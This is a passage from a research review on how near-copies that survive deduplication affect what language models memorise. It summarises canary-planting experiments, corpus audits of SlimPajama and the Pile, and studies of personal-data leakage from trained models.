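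This intervention went further than deduplication, which would have kept one copy of each repeated text. The model may also have stopped memorising some addresses because retraining on different data changes what a model memorises. Still, the result suggests that other text about a person can help a model memorise that person's address, even if it shares little more than a name with the text containing the address. That overlap is far too small for a Jaccard threshold of 0.8 or a 50-token match to detect.

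## Experiments that plant altered copies in the training data

Deduplication changes millions of documents at once, so comparing models trained with and without it can't show how much a single near-copy adds to memorisation. Looking at the copies already in a corpus doesn't show this either, because a passage with many near-copies usually has many exact copies too, and is often a licence or a template that a model could partly guess. If the model reproduces the passage, the reason could be the near-copies, the exact copies or guessing.

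Researchers can separate the causes by writing new passages, called canaries, and planting them in the training data. Because the text is new, they know exactly how many copies the model has seen and how the copies differ. They choose at random which canaries to plant, so on average the planted canaries and the ones left out are equally easy to guess. If the trained model gives the planted canaries higher probabilities than the others, the planting must be the cause.

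### Measuring near-copies in units of exact copies

In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) used canaries to measure how much near-copies add to memorization. They generated 200 canaries of 100 tokens each with the language model Llama-2 7B and randomly chose 100 to plant. For each one, they inserted the original and nine altered versions at random places in a different out-of-copyright book. The 100 books totaled about 8.8 million tokens.

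The researchers then took four existing models with between 1 and 3 billion parameters (GPT-Neo 1.3B, Gemma-2B, Phi-2 and Llama-3.2-1B) and trained them on the books for one epoch. This is continued pretraining, in which a model that has finished its main training learns from new text in the same way.

They measured memorisation with a membership inference test on the original version of each canary. The test divides the model's loss on the canary (the average negative log-probability per token) by Llama-2 7B's loss on the same text, which corrects for canaries that are easy for any model to predict. The score (AUC) is again the chance that the test ranks a planted canary above one left out, and guessing would score 0.5. For GPT-Neo 1.3B, the score was 0.61 with a single copy, 0.96 with ten exact copies, and 0.92 when nine of the ten copies had ten tokens replaced.

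These scores depend heavily on the model and the training settings, so the researchers converted them into numbers of exact copies. They trained further models on one, two, three and up to ten exact copies of each canary, and drew a curve of the score against the number of copies. For any set of altered copies, they could then read off how many exact copies would give the same score. They call this number ν_eq. One of the copies is always the original, so the contribution of each altered copy is

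ρ = (ν_eq − 1) / (n − 1)

where n is the total number of copies, here ten. In one run with ten tokens replaced, ν_eq was 6.36, which gives ρ = 5.36/9, or about 0.60. This quantity, the exact duplicate equivalent, expresses what one near-copy adds to memorisation as a fraction of what an exact copy adds. A near-copy with ρ = 1 adds as much as an exact copy, and one with ρ = 0 adds nothing.

### How ρ falls as the copies change

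The table gives the average results for GPT-Neo 1.3B when the changes fall at random positions and the new words fit the context. The last column is the approximate Jaccard similarity to the original on five-token shingles, calculated for random positions.

| Tokens replaced in 100 | AUC | ρ | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
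| 20 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

As more tokens are changed, similarity falls much faster than ρ. A copy with five changes has a similarity well below the usual deduplication threshold of 0.8, yet it adds 78% as much to memorisation as an exact copy. Copies that only just escape deduplication are therefore among those that matter most for memorisation. The other models gave similar results. With 10% of tokens replaced, ρ ranged from 0.60 in Gemma-2B to 0.65 in GPT-Neo, and with half replaced it ranged from 0.13 to 0.19.

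A rough explanation is that a language model is trained to predict each token separately. If ten tokens in a hundred are altered, the model still trains on the other ninety. That alone would give a ρ of 0.9. The measured ρ is lower, so the altered tokens must also worsen the predictions that use them as context.

Inserting tokens reduced memorization less than replacing them did. Shilov and colleagues cut the canaries into pieces of 20 tokens and put random tokens between consecutive pieces. One token in each gap gave a ρ of 0.83, and ten gave 0.70. Scattering the pieces separately through the training data gave 0.48, so some of the effect comes from the pieces themselves, and the rest must come from their being near each other and in order. The researchers suggest that the model's attention mechanism, which weighs earlier tokens when predicting the next one, learns to ignore the inserted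 tokens, but they did not test this.

Both kinds of deduplication would miss these copies. With one token in each gap, the Jaccard similarity is about 0.69 on five-token shingles, and no shared run is longer than 20 tokens.

Changing the order lowered ρ more. The researchers shuffled short pieces of the canaries and measured the share of token pairs whose order had flipped. With only 10% of pairs flipped, ρ fell to about 0.53. Further shuffling had less effect. With ten-token pieces and half of all pairs flipped, ρ was 0.44, compared with 0.31 when the same pieces were scattered separately.

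Across all these changes, edit distance tracked ρ well, but Jaccard similarity on 13-token shingles was close to zero for most of the altered copies, including many with a high ρ. A developer who uses this Jaccard score can't tell a copy that adds a lot to memorisation from one that adds almost nothing.

The researchers repeated the test with real near-copies from SlimPajama, a large web corpus whose makers had already removed near-duplicate documents. Copies within ten token edits of a passage had a ρ of 0.71, those with 21 to 30 edits had 0.67, and those with 41 to 50 had 0.32. Beyond 20 edits, ρ was higher than for similar numbers of replaced tokens, perhaps because real edits often cluster and leave longer stretches intact. But the test used only 50 passages, and each occurred about 100 times or more in SlimPajama, so GPT-Neo's original training data may have included some of them.

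### Ten versions of one record

Suppose a training corpus contains ten versions of a clinic's 100-token patient summary, and nine differ from the first by ten tokens each. Each of the nine has a Jaccard similarity to the first of about 0.32 if the changes are evenly spaced, or about 0.41 if they fall at random. A pipeline with 14 bands of 8 hashes, the FineWeb setting, would flag a pair at 0.41 only about 1% of the time, and a check requiring at least 0.8 would then reject it. Fewer than 1% of the randomly edited copies would share a run of 50 tokens with the first version, so removing exact runs of that length wouldn't help either, and all ten versions would almost always stay in the corpus.

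With a ρ of 0.60, the model memorises the first version as if it had seen

1 + 9 × 0.60 = 6.4

exact copies. With GPT-Neo's average of 0.65, the figure is 6.9. The other versions benefit as well. Any one of the nine differs from the first in ten tokens and from each of the other eight in about 19, so by the GPT-Neo curve it counts as about 5.4 exact copies. A developer who looked at the deduplication log would conclude that the record occurs once in each version and that there was nothing to remove.

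On the roughly cubic curve from Kandpal and colleagues' results, 6.4 copies would produce about a quarter as much verbatim regurgitation as ten, but about 260 times as much as one. This assumes that ρ, which comes from membership inference, applies equally to extraction.

### From detection to extraction

The evidence for that assumption is mixed. Shilov and colleagues gave two sizes of GPT-Neo the first 50 tokens of each planted canary. They then compared the models' greedy continuations with the real ones using BLEU, which scores the overlap in short word sequences from 0 to 1.

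| Copies in the training data | BLEU, 1.3B model | BLEU, 2.7B model |
|---|---|---|
| One exact copy | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One exact, nine with 50 tokens replaced | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| One exact, nine with 20 tokens replaced | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| One exact, nine with 10 tokens replaced | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| One exact, nine with 1 token replaced | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Ten exact copies | 0.18 | 0.31 |

Near-copies make extraction easier. In the larger model, adding nine copies with ten changes each raised the extraction score 45% as much as adding nine exact copies. With 20 changes the figure was 21%, and with 50 there was almost no effect, although the membership test still gave a ρ of 0.19 for GPT-Neo 1.3B. Heavily edited copies therefore seem to leave a trace that a test can detect but that doesn't help much in recovering the text. The percentages can't be converted into values of ρ because the paper gives no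 extraction scores for two to nine exact copies.

The test also provides little evidence about how editing the copies affects word-for-word reproduction, because even with ten exact copies, the two models reproduced only four and five of the 100 canaries exactly.

Within membership inference, ρ varied little. Three different tests gave values of 0.45 or 0.46 for copies with 20 replaced tokens. Higher learning rates made the canaries much easier to detect but hardly changed the curve of ρ. The curve was similar for the versions of GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The smallest version, with 125 million, memorised far less overall but had a slightly higher ρ. An earlier experiment by Shilov and colleagues in 2024 used a fifth model, CroissantLLM, with 1.3 billion parameters. Its score was 0.90 with ten exact copies and 0.87 when nine of them had four tokens replaced. With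 32 tokens replaced, it was 0.68, still above the 0.59 for a single copy.

Two features of the design limit how far these results generalize. Every canary had ten copies, so the experiments don't show whether ρ is the same for a record with two versions or a template with 10,000. The copies were also close together, with ten in 8.8 million tokens, or one per 880,000. Copies of a private record in a real corpus would be much further apart, and each near-copy might add less if billions of other tokens separate it from the next. The comparison with exact copies, planted just as densely, removes part of this problem but perhaps not all of it.

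### Shared wording or shared meaning

A stricter text comparison could in principle find every copy that matters if memorisation depends on shared words. But if it depends on shared meaning, paraphrases and translations matter too, and no method that compares shingles would be enough.

Shilov and colleagues conclude that wording matters much more than meaning. When they replaced ten tokens, words that fitted the context gave a ρ of 0.65, while random words gave 0.54. That difference of 0.11 is smaller than the drop from replacing five more tokens with sensible words. In another experiment, they used canaries that were close to gibberish, so the copies had hardly any meaning to share, and the curve stayed much the same.

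They also had three chat models paraphrase the canaries, and planted nine paraphrases with each original.

| Paraphrases written by | Share of the original's four-token sequences kept | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | about 8% | 0.13 |
| Mistral-7B | about 16% | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | about 30% | 0.34 |

The more wording a paraphrase kept, the more it added to memorisation. Shared meaning may also have helped a little. Copies with 25 random replacements kept about 34% of four-token sequences, slightly more than GPT-4o's paraphrases, and far more single words, yet their ρ was slightly lower, at 0.29. That gap could instead come from random words disrupting the context.

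Larger models may be more sensitive to meaning. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) studied gradients instead of memorisation. A document's gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that shows how to change the model to reduce its loss on that document fastest. Training on two documents with similar gradients would change the model in similar ways. The paper compared gradients using cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

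In one experiment, researchers made several versions of each of 1,000 educational web pages. They swapped 5% of the characters in some versions, dropped 5% of the words in others, capitalised every other letter in others, and translated the rest into Chinese, French and German. For comparison, they also paired unrelated English pages. In weaker models, several kinds of altered version were no closer to their originals than the unrelated pages were to each other, so language and capitalisation mattered more than content. In more capable models, the versions with the same meaning were consistently closer. This pattern also emerged during training, and larger models reached the same level in fewer steps.

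Kazdan and colleagues describe the gradient for a document x as a sum of three parts:

g(x) = μ + δ_z + ξ_x

Here μ is the part common to all documents, δ_z is the part shared by all documents with the meaning z, and ξ_x is what is left, such as the effect of the particular wording. Once μ is removed, the expected similarity between two documents with the same meaning is roughly the share of the gradient's squared length that comes from δ_z. The experiments suggest that this share grows as models become more capable. (The paper also calls it ρ, but it is a different quantity from the exact duplicate equivalent.)

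At first sight the two papers disagree, and they can't be reconciled simply by saying that gradients have nothing to do with memorisation. If a model takes a small training step of size η on document y, its loss on document x changes by about

−η g(x) · g(y)

where the dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. When the gradients of a page and its translation point in similar directions, training on the translation therefore makes the original page somewhat more probable.

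The results are compatible because of the size and kind of that gain. An exact copy has a cosine similarity of 1 with the original, and a translation has a lower one, so the translation should add only a fraction as much. A low but positive ρ for paraphrases fits this. The gain can also be spread unevenly over the page. A French article about a court case could teach a model which names and legal terms go together, making those words more likely in the English version, without teaching it the order of the English words. Verbatim regurgitation requires nearly every token to be right. The gradient also describes only one training step, whereas memorisation is what remains after all the later steps.

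Model size may also explain some of the difference. All the models in the canary experiments had fewer than 3 billion parameters, and Shilov and colleagues say that larger models trained from scratch might depend more on meaning. The gradient study used exact repeats as a stand-in for translations, because models large enough to recognise translations as duplicates were too expensive to train. It trained models of up to 344 million parameters and measured the loss in quality instead of memorisation. Neither group has tested the effect of size directly by planting translations in the training data of increasingly large models and measuring ρ for each.

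### Biographies planted during full training

A third set of experiments is closer to real training, and its planted texts include private records. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. Each model had a standard version and one trained with planted text. The planted text included book passages, court records with details of the applicants, and biographies of fictional people with details such as birthplace, university and email address.

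The researchers randomly assigned each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 exact copies. Together, the copies made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus. To keep the counts accurate, the researchers also removed 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the planted texts. They searched for exact runs of text, so they could have missed edited versions of some book passages, but the invented biographies had no other versions.

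The table shows how well a membership test based only on the model's loss separated planted texts from texts left out of training. All three columns are for models trained on 500 billion tokens. Random guessing scores 0.5.

| Exact copies | Biographies, 1B model | Biographies, 8B model | Book passages, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
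| 64 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

This test detected almost no trace of a single copy among 500 billion tokens, and memorization of biographies rose most steeply between 4 and 64 copies. Deduplication could therefore help most in this range, where missed near-copies could also do the most harm. If the ρ of 0.65 carries over to these models, sixteen versions of a biography that each differ from the first in 10% of their tokens would have about the same effect on memorization as eleven exact copies.

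The size of the corpus also matters. When the 8-billion-parameter model was trained on 100 billion tokens, an attacker who already knew most of a person's details could infer a missing one with close to 100% accuracy after only 16 copies. With the same number of copies in 500 billion tokens, memorisation was weaker on nearly every test. Wei and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on how often a text occurs relative to the size of the corpus, and recommend diluting sensitive text in more data as well as deduplicating. The two measures work against each other slightly, because deduplication shrinks the corpus. Removing nearly a third of the Pile raised the share of every surviving record by about 45%. A record cut from ten copies to one still makes up a much smaller share than before, but a record whose near-copies all go undetected makes up a larger one.

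The timing of the copies also mattered. In models with 1 billion parameters, text planted only in the first quarter of training had been forgotten by the end, while text planted only in the last quarter was easier to extract than text spread throughout. Continued pretraining resembles the second case because the model trains on the canaries just before the test, so the absolute scores in the ρ experiments are probably higher than full training would give for so few copies. A later near-copy of a record might also refresh what the model would otherwise have forgotten, an effect that ρ doesn't capture.

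*Hubble* gives mixed evidence on whether models learn exact wording. The researchers took many pairs of sentences with the same meaning, planted one sentence from each pair in the training data, and checked which of the two the model gave the higher probability. After as few as four copies, models favoured the sentence they had seen, so they had learned the particular words. Models trained on paraphrased exam questions also did no better than chance on the original questions.

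The biographies gave a different result. The researchers trained two more models in which every copy of a biography was a separate paraphrase, written by GPT-4.1 mini. The models then had to pick a missing detail from a list of candidates, with the rest of the original biography as context. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on exact copies chose correctly 100% of the time, and the one trained on paraphrases did so 89% of the time. When the prompt contained only the person's name, the model trained on paraphrases did better than the one trained on exact copies, at least for biographies with many copies. The smaller model trained on paraphrases could not generate the details as free text at all.

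One likely reason is that exact copies tie a detail to the sentences before it, so the model recalls it only after those sentences. Paraphrases put the same detail in many different contexts, where only the person's name stays the same. This fits the finding that larger models respond more to content, but it isn't clear evidence that they remember meaning alone. The researchers accepted a paraphrase only if a program that matched text found all of the person's details in it. An email address was therefore the same string in every version, and it always appeared with the same name.

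Private records often vary in the same way. A patient's name, date of birth and diagnosis may stay the same across a referral, a discharge letter and an insurance form that share no other wording. A low ρ for the sentences in those documents would suggest that the model is unlikely to reproduce any of them in full, but it could still give the diagnosis when prompted with the patient's name.

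## What remains in corpora already deduplicated

A corpus with no duplicate documents can still repeat the same passages many times. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), which compares ten large corpora, reports no identical documents in C4, because C4's makers had filtered them out. Yet Lee and colleagues found one sentence that appears 61,036 times in C4. To find what deduplication leaves behind, researchers have to search for repeated passages, which takes far more computing than comparing documents. Shilov and colleagues searched the web corpus SlimPajama this way in the study that measured ρ, the effect of a near-copy on memorisation as a fraction of an exact copy's.

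### Counting near-copies in SlimPajama

SlimPajama contains 627 billion tokens. Its makers started with a larger corpus, RedPajama, and removed documents that had a Jaccard similarity above 0.8 with another document, computed over shingles of length 13. This removed 49.6% of the bytes in RedPajama.

Shilov and colleagues first listed every run of 100 tokens that occurs verbatim more than once. More than 50 million runs occur at least 100 times, more than 700,000 at least 1,000 times, and more than 30,000 at least 10,000 times. The number of separate passages may be much smaller, since one 600-token licence contains 501 overlapping runs of 100 tokens.

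They then picked 100 runs at random from those with about 1,000 exact copies, leaving out runs with fewer than 46 different tokens, such as long stretches of blank space. To find near-copies, they moved a 100-token window through the corpus one token at a time and recorded every window within 50 edits of a chosen run. They define an edit in their methods section as inserting, deleting or substituting one token. The main text has "single-character edits" instead, which seems to be a slip, because they equate ten edits with a change to 10% of the tokens, and ten characters would be only 2% or 3% of a 100-token passage.

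Even with shortcuts, scanning 5% of the corpus took 96 hours on 80 processors. The researchers extrapolated from that 5% to the whole corpus, assuming near-copies are spread evenly. This is reasonable because the corpus was in random order and the exact copies were spread evenly. The table gives the average number of near-copies per run, on top of the 1,000 exact copies.

| Token edits, at most | Further near-copies |
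|---|---|
| 5 | about 1,000 |
| 10 | about 3,000 |
| 14 | about 4,000 |
| 24 | about 9,000 |
| 50 | more than 24,000 |

Within 14 edits, ρ is between 0.6 and 1.0, so the 4,000 near-copies would add as much to memorisation as 2,400 to 4,000 exact ones, well above the 1,000 exact copies. This estimate assumes that a ρ measured with ten copies also holds for thousands. The researchers also counted near-copies more strictly, comparing tokens position by position, so that one inserted token misaligns everything after it. They still found about 3,000 near-copies within 20 changes and 8,000 within 40.

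Passages repeated less often also had near-copies. For passages with about 100 exact copies, including copies within 8 edits doubled the total, and including those within 20 edits raised it to ten times the number of exact copies.

Many of the near-copies come from templates, such as a series of Wikipedia articles about French communes (municipalities) with almost identical wording apart from the name and a few details. Shilov and colleagues also found software licences with small differences in formatting, and nearly verbatim excerpts from books. The book excerpts are the most relevant to copyright, although widely quoted old books would also produce them.

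### What a 50-token rule would leave

Shilov and colleagues also simulated sequence-level deduplication by discarding every near-copy that shared a run of 50 tokens with the chosen passage. On average, about 2,500 near-copies per passage remained within 20 edits, and about 6,000 within 30. Judging by the counts in the table, the rule leaves somewhere between a quarter and two-thirds of the near-copies at these distances. Even when a shared run of 20 tokens was enough for removal, thousands remained between 20 and 50 edits.

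These figures are probably too high, because the simulation compared each near-copy only with the chosen passage. Suppose a licence exists in two layouts that share no run of 50 tokens, with 1,000 copies of one and 500 of the other. The simulation would keep all 500 copies of the second layout, whereas a real sequence-level tool would cut them to one because they are identical. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge such matches but expected the comparison with the chosen passage to capture most of the effect. Deduplicating the whole corpus would have taken too much computation. The simulation also makes a smaller error in the other direction, because a real tool cuts only the matching stretch and leaves the rest of the near-copy in place.

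The conclusion would hold for passages this common even if the count were far too high. If a real tool removed 90% of the 2,500 survivors, the remaining 250 would have the same effect as 75 exact copies, given a ρ of 0.3. In the *Hubble* experiments, which used a training corpus of similar size, 64 exact copies were enough for a membership test to detect planted texts almost perfectly in the larger model.

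### Near-copies in the Pile

An average over 100 passages can hide large differences between them. Shilov and colleagues reported the spread in their 2024 audit of the Pile, a less thoroughly cleaned corpus. *What's In My Big Data?* counts 139 million documents in the Pile that have at least one identical copy. Some of these copies exist because the Pile's makers deliberately repeated some sources.

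The 2024 audit searched for near-copies of 2,000 100-token sequences, each of which had between 32 and 1,024 exact copies. Almost 15% of the sequences had a near-copy with one token replaced, and almost 30% had one with four or fewer replaced. For 10% of the sequences, near-copies with up to four replacements outnumbered exact copies. The near-copies were therefore concentrated in a minority of sequences, and the SlimPajama averages may also depend heavily on a minority of templates.

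The Pile figures are lower bounds because the researchers used a version of the corpus without its copyrighted parts, which left about 80% of the original. To save computing time, they also looked for near-copies only among runs that occur at least twice. Such a search can miss private records. If a clinical note exists in ten versions that differ by a few words in every stretch of 100 tokens, none of those stretches has an exact copy. Neither audit would have selected such a note, because both started from passages with many exact copies.

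If passages with more exact copies also tend to have more hidden near-copies, the near-copies explain part of the steep increase that Kandpal and colleagues measured, and exact repetition alone has a smaller effect than it appears to.

### Searching from the model's output

In *Near-Duplicate Sequence Search at Scale for Large Language Model Memorization Evaluation*, Peng, Wang and Deng (2023) started with text that models had generated and searched the training data for near-copies of it.

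The difficulty is that a near-copy can start and end anywhere. A document of 1,000 tokens contains about 450,000 different sequences of 50 tokens or more. Peng and colleagues used the fact that neighbouring sequences often have the same smallest hash value, so an index can store them as one group. For a document of n tokens and a minimum length of t, the average number of groups per hash function is

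2(n + 1) / (t + 1) − 1

or about 38 for the 1,000-token document.

Researchers generated 1,000 texts from each of two GPT-Neo models without a prompt, cut the texts into 32-token pieces, and searched for each piece in the Pile, the models' training data. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, 2.3% of pieces had a match at a similarity threshold of 1.0, 3.3% at 0.9 and 4.8% at 0.8, so allowing small differences about doubled the share with a match. For the 2.7-billion-parameter model, 7.2% had a match at 0.8.

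This similarity measure is looser than the one developers use for deduplication. It compares the sets of single tokens in two sequences, ignoring their order, and the search estimates it from only 32 hash values. A pair with a true similarity of 0.95 would match on all 32 values about 19% of the time, so even a score of 1.0 doesn't guarantee a verbatim copy.

A match also doesn't mean that the model has revealed anything private. In one of the examples that Peng and colleagues print, the model generated the heading of an American appeal court decision. The heading has the same form as one in the Pile, but a different defendant and case number. The model had learned how such headings look. The other example is a software licence.

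Peng and colleagues also searched OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data whose makers had removed exact and near-duplicate texts. For 100 pieces of GPT-2 output, they found no exact match but an average of 13 near-copies at a similarity of 0.7. This suggests that similar passages survive in a corpus deduplicated document by document, but the average is a rough measure. At 0.7, two sequences can differ in about one in six of their distinct tokens and share the rest in any order, and a few pieces of standard wording could account for most of the average.

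### Close neighbours in FineWeb-Edu

Kazdan and colleagues looked for documents with similar meaning in FineWeb-Edu-Dedup, a deduplicated corpus of 192 million educational web pages. They took random samples of 10,000 to 100 million documents, embedded each document with a small neural network, and measured its cosine similarity to its nearest neighbour.

Nearest neighbours get closer as a sample grows, because there are more documents to choose from. Up to about a million documents, the gap between neighbours shrank at the rate a simple power law predicts. Beyond ten million, it shrank much faster. In a corpus of 44 million documents written by language models, the faster shrinking began at a sample size about a tenth as large.

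Near-copies that survived deduplication could produce this pattern. If a page has one near-copy among the 192 million, a sample of 10,000 that includes the page has only about a 0.005% chance of also including the copy, compared with 52% for a sample of 100 million. But two pages about photosynthesis written independently could produce the same pattern. The embeddings measure meaning, so the study can't show how many of the close neighbours share wording. It also did not count personal data.

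A small random sample is a poor test of whether a corpus is clean, because a 1% sample has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing both members of any given pair of duplicates. The SlimPajama audit avoided this problem by choosing its passages first and then searching for their copies, so a 5% scan had a 5% chance of finding each copy.

### How often personal details occur

The SlimPajama audit shows that near-copies survive deduplication, but private records are a different kind of text from the passages it examined. Shilov and colleagues chose those passages because they were heavily repeated, and did not expect randomly chosen ones to have many near-copies. They write that "a thorough quantification of the issue is still required", and that how it is done should depend on the purpose, such as privacy. Their scan would also need changing for rarer text, because if a record had ten near-copies,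 a search of 5% of the corpus would miss all of them about 60% of the time.

Personal details can repeat far less often than the audited passages. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023) examined 118,161 short records from cases at the European Court of Human Rights. At least 90% of the pieces of personal information, such as people's names, had fewer than three duplicates, so deduplication has few copies of such details to remove or miss.

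Signatures and quoted replies make emails more repetitive. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports how often email addresses from the American company Enron occur in the Pile, and how often an attacker could recover them from a model. The totals combine 63 runs of the experiment.

| Occurrences of the address | Addresses tested | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,806 | 3 (0.2%) |
| 50 or more | 4,422 | 1,191 (27%) |

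The recovery rate barely changed up to 13 occurrences and then rose steeply. About 80% of the addresses occurred 13 times or fewer, while the other 20% accounted for 83% of all recoveries. Phone numbers followed a similar pattern, with recovery rising from 1.4% to 26.3%.

If repetition causes this difference, cutting an address from 60 occurrences to 10 would protect its owner much more than cutting it from 10 to 1. But the count includes every occurrence of an address, whatever text surrounds it. Two unrelated emails from the same person may share only a signature, and neither document-level nor sequence-level deduplication would usually catch that overlap. A direct audit would count addresses like these in a corpus before and after deduplication, with separate counts for signatures and copied messages.

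## Personal data in released models

Researchers have recovered names, email addresses and phone numbers from trained models. Deduplication could have prevented only part of this leakage, because some details appear only once in the training data and a model can guess others from the prompt.

### Contact details in the Pile

Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, used a program to search the Pile for email addresses, American phone numbers and IP addresses. They estimate that it contains about 12.6 million email addresses, 4.4 million IP addresses and 307,000 phone numbers, counting every occurrence. They checked 1,000 of the program's detections by hand and kept the 483 that were genuine. They then gave six Pythia models up to 80 tokens of the text that precedes each item in the Pile and compared the models' greedy continuations with the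 item. The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, completed 13.6% of the items exactly, and the smallest, with 160 million, completed 2.7%.

| Type | Items | 160M model | 1.4B model | 6.9B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 214 | 2.3% | 16.4% | 19.6% |
| IP addresses | 127 | 4.7% | 11.8% | 14.2% |
| Phone numbers without country code | 61 | 1.6% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Phone numbers with +1 | 81 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 4.9% |

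The largest model completed only six of the 142 phone numbers. It got the area code right about five times as often as the whole number, and an area code could still reveal roughly where somebody lives. (The item counts are calculated from the published percentages.)

It is hard to tell from this how much deduplication would have helped. The main text names the Pile as the training data but doesn't mention the deduplicated version or report how often each item occurs. The researchers sampled occurrences, so frequent items are probably overrepresented. Within the same kind of source, an address with 100 occurrences was 100 times as likely to enter the test as an address with one.

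In the Enron experiments, attackers recovered 27% of the addresses that appeared at least 50 times and 0.2% of those that appeared once. If each address in the Pythia test had one of those two recovery rates, about 73% would have to be in the frequent group to produce the 19.6%. The two tests were not designed to be compared, so this is only a rough sign that repetition accounts for much of the leakage.

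Even then, deduplication might have achieved little, because both document-level and sequence-level methods usually miss short details repeated on otherwise different pages. The deduplicated Pythia models are public, so anyone with the 483 prompts could check whether deduplication helps.

### Details that occur only once

Kandpal and colleagues found that models seldom generate passages that occur only once in the training data. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) inserted sequences into training data and also linked memorisation to repetition. However, they report that versions of Pythia from later in training memorised new sequences more readily, so better models may need fewer repetitions.

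Language models seem to retain some sequences that appear only once in their training data. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, studied Pythia 1B, trained on the deduplicated Pile, and Amber, a 7-billion-parameter model. They chose sequences that appeared once, early in training, and that compress poorly, which excludes lists of numbers and other simple patterns. They then prompted each model with the first 32 tokens of a sequence and counted the edits needed to turn its continuation into the real next 64 tokens.

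The models had memorised very few of these sequences, and most of what they memorised was still repeated text. But they did not steadily forget those few as training continued. Some continuations were more than 50 edits from the original at step 10,000 and came within 10 edits during the next 10,000 steps, although the sequence had not appeared again in training.

Duan and colleagues suspected that the text was already in the weights. They added small random changes to the weights of the step-10,000 model, repeated this 200 times and kept the output closest to each sequence. This recovered sequences that the model reproduced later in training, but not sequences that it never reproduced or had not yet been trained on. Sampling 200 continuations at each of four levels of randomness did not reliably recover the first group. An attacker who downloads a model could therefore recover more text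 than an attacker who can only send it prompts.

The older and newer findings are compatible because they concern different events. Kandpal and colleagues let models write freely, so a model had to produce the context as well as the secret:

P(context and secret) = P(context) × P(secret | context)

A model that gives each token of a 32-token context a probability of 0.1 will write that context unprompted about once in 10³² attempts, even if it always completes the secret that follows. Duan and colleagues supplied the context, so the model did not have to generate it.

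Even a low average rate can affect many people. At the Enron rate for addresses that occur once, a model trained on a million such addresses would reveal about 1,700 of them. That rate is based on only three successes, so the true number could be between about 340 and 4,900.

A sequence counted as appearing "once" may still have near-copies in the training data. In the strictest version of their test, Duan and colleagues excluded any sequence that shared a run of 30 tokens with another training example, but this does not exclude sequences whose near-copies have only shorter matching runs. Both examples printed in the paper look like stock text. One is an automatic reply from a chat channel for users of the Ubuntu operating system, and the other is a blogger's disclaimer about product claims. When the model got the Ubuntu reply wrong, it produced a similar message with an extra instruction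 for joining the Spanish channel, which suggests that the training data contained other versions.

A "forgotten" sequence could also have come back because the model saw near-copies of it later in training. The comparison with unseen sequences doesn't rule this out, because the researchers chose the returning sequences because they later came back, and didn't choose the unseen ones in a similar way. So the study may partly measure the effect of near-copies that survived two rounds of deduplication. For someone whose record is in the corpus, this is hardly more reassuring than memorisation from a single copy.

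A model can also complete some text that appeared only once in its training data without having memorised it. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, compared a continuation's probability after its real opening with its average probability after randomly chosen openings. If the ratio is low, the continuation is common. For example, "John Doe" is a likely ending for many sentences about a murder, whether or not the model has memorised any of them.

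In a set of sequences that each occur once in the training data, about 40% were common by this measure, and the rest were tied to their particular openings. The method is less reliable for private records because a common ending can still be sensitive. For example, "type 2 diabetes" is likely after many medical openings, so the researcher's threshold for the ratio determines whether the test counts it as memorised after one patient's name.

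### Memory or a good guess

A language model can sometimes guess contact details from the prompt without having memorized them. Given "Write to Ines Marlow at", for example, a person or a model could reasonably guess ines.marlow@gmail.com. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* that such guesses explain most reported leaks of contact details.

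They scored how much of each item its prompt reveals by dividing the length of the longest run of characters the two share by the length of the item, with adjustments for the formats of email addresses and phone numbers. They tested three multilingual models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on contact details in 32 languages from mC4, the models' training corpus. The table shows the results for the largest model when prompted with the 100 tokens before each item.

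| | Completed exactly | Average overlap when it succeeded | Average overlap when it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 1.08% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Phone numbers | 0.23% | 0.85 | 0.18 |

When the overlap was below half, the success rate was close to zero in every language. Many of the phone numbers the model completed came right after a fax number that differed by a digit or two.

Prompts that gave only a few facts about a person, such as a name, recovered about 0.06% of email addresses. Roughly 80% of the recovered addresses were Gmail addresses, and most of them closely followed the owner's name. The models also recovered a few phone numbers, all in Russian, but each time the email address in the prompt already contained the digits. Luo and colleagues tested contact details that were not in the training data as well. The models assigned these higher probabilities as the overlap rose,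 much as they did with the training items, and completed some exactly.

The 13.6% figure for Pythia may overstate memorization. The 80 tokens before an email address will often include its owner's name, and may include the same address from earlier on the page. Subramani and colleagues did not test addresses outside the Pile for comparison, so some of their 66 exact completions could be good guesses.

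But the near-zero rates don't show that models rarely memorise contact details that occur often. The main results pool all items, regardless of how often they occur in mC4. If most occur only a few times, the evidence on repetition would also predict an average close to zero, even if models memorised a small group of frequently repeated addresses. Leaving out prompts with a high overlap also removes addresses that a model has memorised but could have guessed anyway. The three models are also small by current standards and divide their capacity among at least 61 languages.

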